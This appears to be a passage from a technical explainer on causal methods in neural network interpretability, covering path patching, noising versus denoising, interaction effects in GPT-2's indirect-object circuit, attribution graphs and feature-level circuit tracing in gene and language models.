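Redundant variables have the opposite effect and hide real links. Suppose the data include a second measure of lung damage that correlates at 0.99 with the first and has no effect of its own. Fixing it reduces the association between lung damage and breathlessness from 0.5 to 0.08. If the two measures were identical, the covariance matrix would have no inverse. Perturbing a model's input can fail in the same way. When two earlier tool calls both return the customer number an agent needs, changing either output alone may not affect the agent's next step, because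 the agent can still get the number from the other.

Changing one input while fixing the rest can also produce combinations that never appeared in training. For example, a model might receive temperature readings from two thermometers, A and B, that always agreed in the training data. The rules Y = A, Y = B and Y = 2A − B would all fit that data perfectly. But if an experimenter raises A by one degree and holds B fixed, Y rises by 1 under the first rule, by 0 under the second and by 2 under the third. The experiment correctly measures how the model responds to A, but that response depends on which rule the model learned, and the training data did not determine which one that would be.

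## Direct and relayed effects between parts of a network

When an experimenter changes one input to a network and holds the others fixed, the network's activations can still change. An experimenter with access to those activations can hold them fixed too, and so separate direct from relayed effects between components.

### What patching one component measures

Activation patching, like ablation, lets every later layer respond, so it measures a component's total effect on later components. If components A, B and C are in successive layers, and replacing A's activation with its value from another prompt changes C, the change may have gone straight from A to C through the residual stream, or B may have relayed it.

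If the components followed the numerical chain with the shortcut, raising A by one unit would raise C by 0.7, with 0.3 coming directly from A and 0.4 through B. Patching A measures only the total effect of 0.7.

### Patching a single path

Path patching measures the direct part by stopping B from responding:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every component's activation.
2. Run it on a second prompt, the donor, and store A's activation.
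3. Run the original prompt again with A at its donor value, but hold every component between A and C at its original value. Record C's new activation.
4. To see how this affects the output, run the original prompt once more with only C at its new value, and let everything after C respond.

In the example, B stays fixed in step 3, so C rises by 0.3. To measure the relayed effect, the researcher gives B the value it takes when A changes, but leaves A's own contribution to C at its original value. C then rises by 0.4.

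Whether an effect counts as direct depends on the list of variables. If a researcher freezes the attention heads but lets the feed-forward blocks respond, an effect that a feed-forward block relays will count as direct. Path patching also takes many more experiments than patching individual heads. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so patching each head takes 144 experiments, but there are 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

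### A chain that only the probes found

Path patching can rule out a chain that a probe suggests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that only an intervention supports a claim about the effects of changing activations, and only under the conditions tested.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, compared the two kinds of evidence in a task with an obvious chain of steps. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right. The answer is

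⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, one can compute 16¹ = 16, divide 255 by 16 to get about 15.9, round down to 15, and take the remainder after dividing 15 by 16, which is 15. Three separately trained models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

Linear probes found each step roughly where it would appear if the network computed the steps in a chain. At the token for D, they could read B^D almost perfectly just after the first layer, and the quotient N / B^D most accurately two layers later. They explained 96% of the variation in the quotient, compared with 50% for a linear formula that predicted it directly from N, B and D. They read the answer most accurately near the end of the network, at the positions where the model writes its output. But they could read some of the intermediate quantities almost as well from untrained networks.

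If the model used this chain, the output positions would probably read the quotient from the token for D. Darade and Thorat tested this by patching only that route. They ran the model on an original prompt and a donor prompt, then replaced what the output positions could read from the D token with the donor's version. They did not change the D token's own activations or anything else that read from them.

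| What differed in the donor prompt | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The quotient depends on N and B as well as D, so a route that carried it should have changed the answer in all three cases, but the answer changed only for the digit position. The activations at the D token contain the quotient, but the output positions don't use it.

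Darade and Thorat then searched for a small set of attention routes that could do the task without the others. The set they found reached 93.4% accuracy using about 20% of the possible connections. N, B and D travelled mostly separately and came together only at the output positions, which in a causal graph would be three arrows into one effect instead of a chain. But Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the steps of the formula could still take place there.

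### When the parts don't add up

In a linear system, the direct and relayed effects add up to the total effect. In a network, they may not. Suppose an early component has the value u, a later component m copies it, and the output multiplies the two:

m = u

y = u · m

Moving u from 0 to 1 also moves m from 0 to 1, so y rises by 1. Path patching gives the other combinations:

| What changes | u | m | y |
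|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct path only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relayed path only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both paths | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The direct and indirect effects are each 0, but the total effect is 1. The difference is an interaction effect, which appears only when both paths carry the change. Pearl's aspirin example has the same structure, with u as the drug and m as the aspirin that the patient takes only when on the drug.

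The result also depends on the starting point. If a researcher starts with u and m at 1 and sets m back to 0, y falls from 1 to 0, so m now appears responsible for the whole effect. Resetting u's direct path in the same way also lowers y by 1, so the two parts now add up to 2.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that both versions are in use. In denoising, a researcher runs the model on an altered prompt and restores one component to its value from the original prompt. In noising, which is more common, the researcher runs the original prompt and gives one component its value from the altered prompt. Denoising measures the indirect effect as Pearl defined it. Noising measures the same effect plus the interaction, which is

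Y(original) − Y(altered, component restored) − Y(original, component altered) + Y(altered)

where Y is the output. For m in the example, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction can be no larger than the change in the component, times the change in everything that bypasses it, times the greatest curvature of the rest of the network between the two prompts. The interaction is therefore zero if the rest of the network is linear, and it tends to be small if the prompts are similar.

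### Interactions in GPT-2

The best-known test case is indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for this behavior. Some early heads detect that a name appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to make the "name mover" heads attend less to the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

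Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In the altered prompts, no name appeared twice. The score was the model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one.

| Heads | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest name mover | 1 | 12 |
| Four backup name movers | 4 to 12 | 15 to 128 |
| Nine early heads that help to detect the repeated name | 19 to 139 | 2 to 26 |

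Restoring the strongest name mover in an altered prompt raised the score by 2.58, but removing its information from an original prompt lowered the score by only 0.29. The early heads showed the opposite pattern, since restoring one alone does little while the other heads it depends on are still processing a prompt without a repeated name. Testing only by restoring heads, known as denoising, would have missed nearly all the heads at the start of the chain.

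The two rankings agree more when the altered prompts are more similar to the originals. When the altered prompts only swapped the two names, the correlation between the rankings was 0.92, compared with 0.51 for the prompts without a repeated name. But with swapped names, noising left all four induction heads (a type of early head) out of the top 26. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation for prompts without a repeated name was only 0.15.

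Patching two heads together gives some information about whether one relays the other's effect. In a pure chain A → B → C, patching A makes no difference to C once B is fixed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each of the nine early heads with each of the four S-inhibition heads. In all 36 pairs, patching either head reduced the other's effect, as one would expect if the S-inhibition heads relay the early heads' information. But two independent components whose outputs are multiplied would give the same result, so the test doesn't prove that a chain exists.

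Groups of heads can interact strongly too. Patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score by about 4.8, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is working but favour the wrong name when it isn't.

Researchers can easily miss these problems when they test their methods on artificial networks. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 transformers compiled from short programs, a common source of networks with known circuits. In 99 of them, the interactions were essentially zero.

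### Attribution graphs

Researchers can build an approximation of the network in which the direct effects are linear, instead of patching one path at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed such a method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The result, which they call an attribution graph, describes how a model arrived at one output for one prompt.

The variables in the graph are features rather than neurons or attention heads. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward blocks using features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.

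They then build the graph as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and replace the feed-forward blocks with the features.
2. Add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce the model's activations exactly, so that the replacement gives the same output as the model.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values for this prompt.
4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to each later one it affects. The strength of the arrow is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.
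5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows that have the most influence on the output, whether directly or through others.

After the third step, the only nonlinear part left is the threshold at which each feature becomes active. The total input to a feature is therefore the sum of its incoming arrows, each of which carries only a direct effect. An effect relayed by other features appears as a path of several arrows. The matrix series used earlier for total effects gives the combined influence of all the paths, as long as no feature crosses its threshold. The software package *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, computes the direct effects for any model with trained transcoders.

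In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each led to features for writing that word's first letter. Those led to a feature for writing "DAG", which led to the output. The graph also had direct arrows from the word features to the output. Transitive reduction would have deleted these arrows because the chain already connects the same features to the output.

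Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes, with a 20% reduction in the share of the behaviour that the graph explains. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

### What the replacement leaves out

Freezing attention removes any effect that one feature has on where the model attends. The graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. In the "DAG" example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention, which their method doesn't explain. If a chain passes through an attention pattern, the graph would have a gap there.

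Error nodes cause another kind of gap because they have no incoming arrows. If part of a chain goes through activations that the features fail to reproduce, the chain appears to start at the error node.

The features may also produce the right output in a different way than the model does. Without the error nodes and frozen attention, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside the original model and compared its response with the graphs' predictions. The two generally agreed in direction and pattern, with some exceptions.

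A direct arrow in the replacement model may represent an indirect effect in the original model. A feature in layer 2 can contribute directly to the feed-forward output of layer 10, even if the original model carries that information through several feed-forward blocks in between. This makes the graphs much simpler, partly by dropping intermediaries from the list of variables.

### Tracing features through gene models

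Another way to link features is to remove one and see which later features change. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applies this method to Geneformer and scGPT, the models of gene activity in which Kendiukhov had found attention to be a poor guide to regulation. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a small number of active features.

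In the main experiment, he chose 30 features in each of four layers of Geneformer and set each one to zero in 200 cells. He then reran all the later layers and compared every later feature with its normal value. He drew an arrow from the zeroed feature to a later one if the average change in the later feature was more than half the standard deviation of that change, and the change was in the same direction in over 70% of cells.

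This procedure measures total effects. Only an arrow to the very next layer is sure to bypass all the other features, because no layer of features lies between its ends. Kendiukhov's counts for each layer imply that these make up about 16% of the arrows in Geneformer. The other 84% cross at least one layer in between, so they may be partly or wholly relayed. (The total number of arrows is uncertain. The paper gives 52,116, but the counts for the four layers add up to 164,872.)

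One of the paper's main examples has the form of a chain. Removing a DNA damage feature in layer 0 weakened another DNA damage feature in layer 5 by an average of 3.84 standard deviations, and removing the layer 5 feature weakened a cell division feature in layer 17 by an average of 2.66. Removing the layer 0 feature also weakened the layer 17 feature, by 2.30 standard deviations. Kendiukhov describes this last effect as a "skip connection" that bypasses layer 5. But layer 5 was free to respond, so a pure chain would also produce an effect of layer 0 on layer 17. To test whether the effect bypasses the layer 5 feature, he would have to remove the layer 0 feature while holding the layer 5 feature at its normal value. Other features in between could still relay the effect, so a full test would have to hold them fixed too.

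The scores can't be used in a table of total effects that is to be inverted either, because each change is measured in units of its own standard deviation rather than per unit of the source feature.

In the follow-up *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed each of the 4,065 features that were active often enough in layer 5 and measured the response in layers 6, 11 and 17. This gave 1,393,850 arrows, half of them ending in layer 6. The other half ended in layers 11 and 17, so they may represent relayed effects. Testing every feature keeps the choice of sources from biasing the graph, but it doesn't separate direct from relayed effects.

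Even a correct graph of the model's features may not describe real cells. In the first study, Kendiukhov used the graph's arrows to predict effects between pairs of genes, then compared the predictions with experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. The predicted direction of the effect was right in 56.4% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A sparse graph fitted to features

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, fitted a graph to the features' activity instead of removing features from the network. They recorded activations from layer 12 of GPT-2 medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning tests and trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, 13 of which were active on each question. For each test, they took the 64 most frequently active features and looked for a table of weights W that predicted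 each feature from the others:

C ≈ CW

where C lists the features' activations on every question. The fitting process penalised large weights and loops. The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows, or about 6% of the possible number.

Predicting each feature from all the others at once can remove relayed links, for the same reason that partial correlation can. But the arrows in the resulting graph can't represent how one feature affects another inside GPT-2, because all the features come from the same layer. The model computes a layer's activations from earlier layers, so changing one feature in layer 12 doesn't affect another in that layer while the model processes a question. At best, the graph describes which features tend to occur together once the others are known, perhaps because of shared causes in earlier layers.

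Meherab and colleagues evaluated the graphs with a "causal fidelity score". They set a feature to zero and measured the average change in the features it points to. The score is this change for features with many outgoing arrows, divided by the change for random features. The graphs scored 5.65 on average. Choosing features by how much their activation varied gave 3.38, by the size of their activation 2.48, and at random 1.03.

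However, the calculation sets the feature to zero in the fitted equation, not in GPT-2 itself. The calculated effect is the feature's activation multiplied by the weights in W, so a graph whose arrows were all wrong could still score well. A random feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero by definition, which often pushed the ratio to its maximum of 10. The score shows that some features have much larger fitted weights than others, but it doesn't test whether removing a feature from GPT-2 would have the predicted effect.

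### Backup causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that intervening on one component of the real network at a time has two systematic faults.

Tests that disable one component at a time miss backup causes. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would break it, stopping only one of them makes no difference, so it looks as if neither rock mattered. In a network, two components might each be enough to produce an output, or one might take over only when the other fails.

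Mueller's second point is that dependence isn't transitive, as in the earlier example of the smokers and the chemical accident. In a network, transitivity can fail when A affects B and also triggers something that cancels B's effect on C. So a researcher who has found arrows from A to B and from B to C can't assume that A affects C.

Mueller describes conditions that guarantee transitivity. One set requires that every path from A to C goes through B, and that A can make B take any of its possible values. Single neurons, heads and features are unlikely to meet these conditions because so many other paths bypass them.

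Many methods for recovering causal chains can miss earlier steps because they keep only components that measurably change the final output. In a circuit that Mueller and other researchers had found earlier in Pythia-70M, a small language model, a feature for continuing a numbered list appeared in layer 3 with nothing leading to it. When Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, he found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

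Mueller argues that missing a few components could matter even if it lets a search finish, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the omissions could hide those kinds in particular. He also argues that a partial cause can go undetected even though effects in networks are a matter of degree. A may have very little effect on the output even when A strongly affects B and B strongly affects the output, and researchers usually apply a cut-off. But he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated components in a large language model that were fully redundant at the same time. When several causes of one effect add up, as they often do, each is detectable.

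As a practical remedy, he favours testing in both directions, by removing a component where it is active (noising) and activating it where it is not (denoising). The GPT-2 results support this, since noising understated the importance of the backup name movers and denoising missed most of the early heads.

Testing in both directions still doesn't show which component backs up which. Vaidvanathan, Mueller and colleagues found that three of those four backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the main name movers were working. The effect of another head, which looked unimportant by itself, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they disabled the name movers. They could see this only by removing components in combination, and the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all.

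Results from removing several features together are also easy to misread. In his follow-up on Geneformer, Kendiukhov removed related features three at a time and found that the combined effect was about 59% of the sum of the separate effects. He concluded that the features were redundant. But redundancy makes the combined effect greater than the sum, because if either of two features is enough, removing one does nothing and removing both has a large effect. One would expect a combined effect smaller than the sum if the features form a chain, if their outputs are multiplied, or if the first removal has already silenced the target.

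On transitivity, Mueller advises treating each arrow as a claim about only the two components it connects, and keeping components that affect later ones even if they have no measurable effect on the output. A chain from A to B to C can then stand even if no effect of A on C is found. Bello and Honorio showed, for experiments on ordinary variables, that one can recover a chain without detecting its relayed effects, provided that every direct link is detectable. In a network, this means recording how B responds to A and how C responds to B, as well as how the output responds to each of them.
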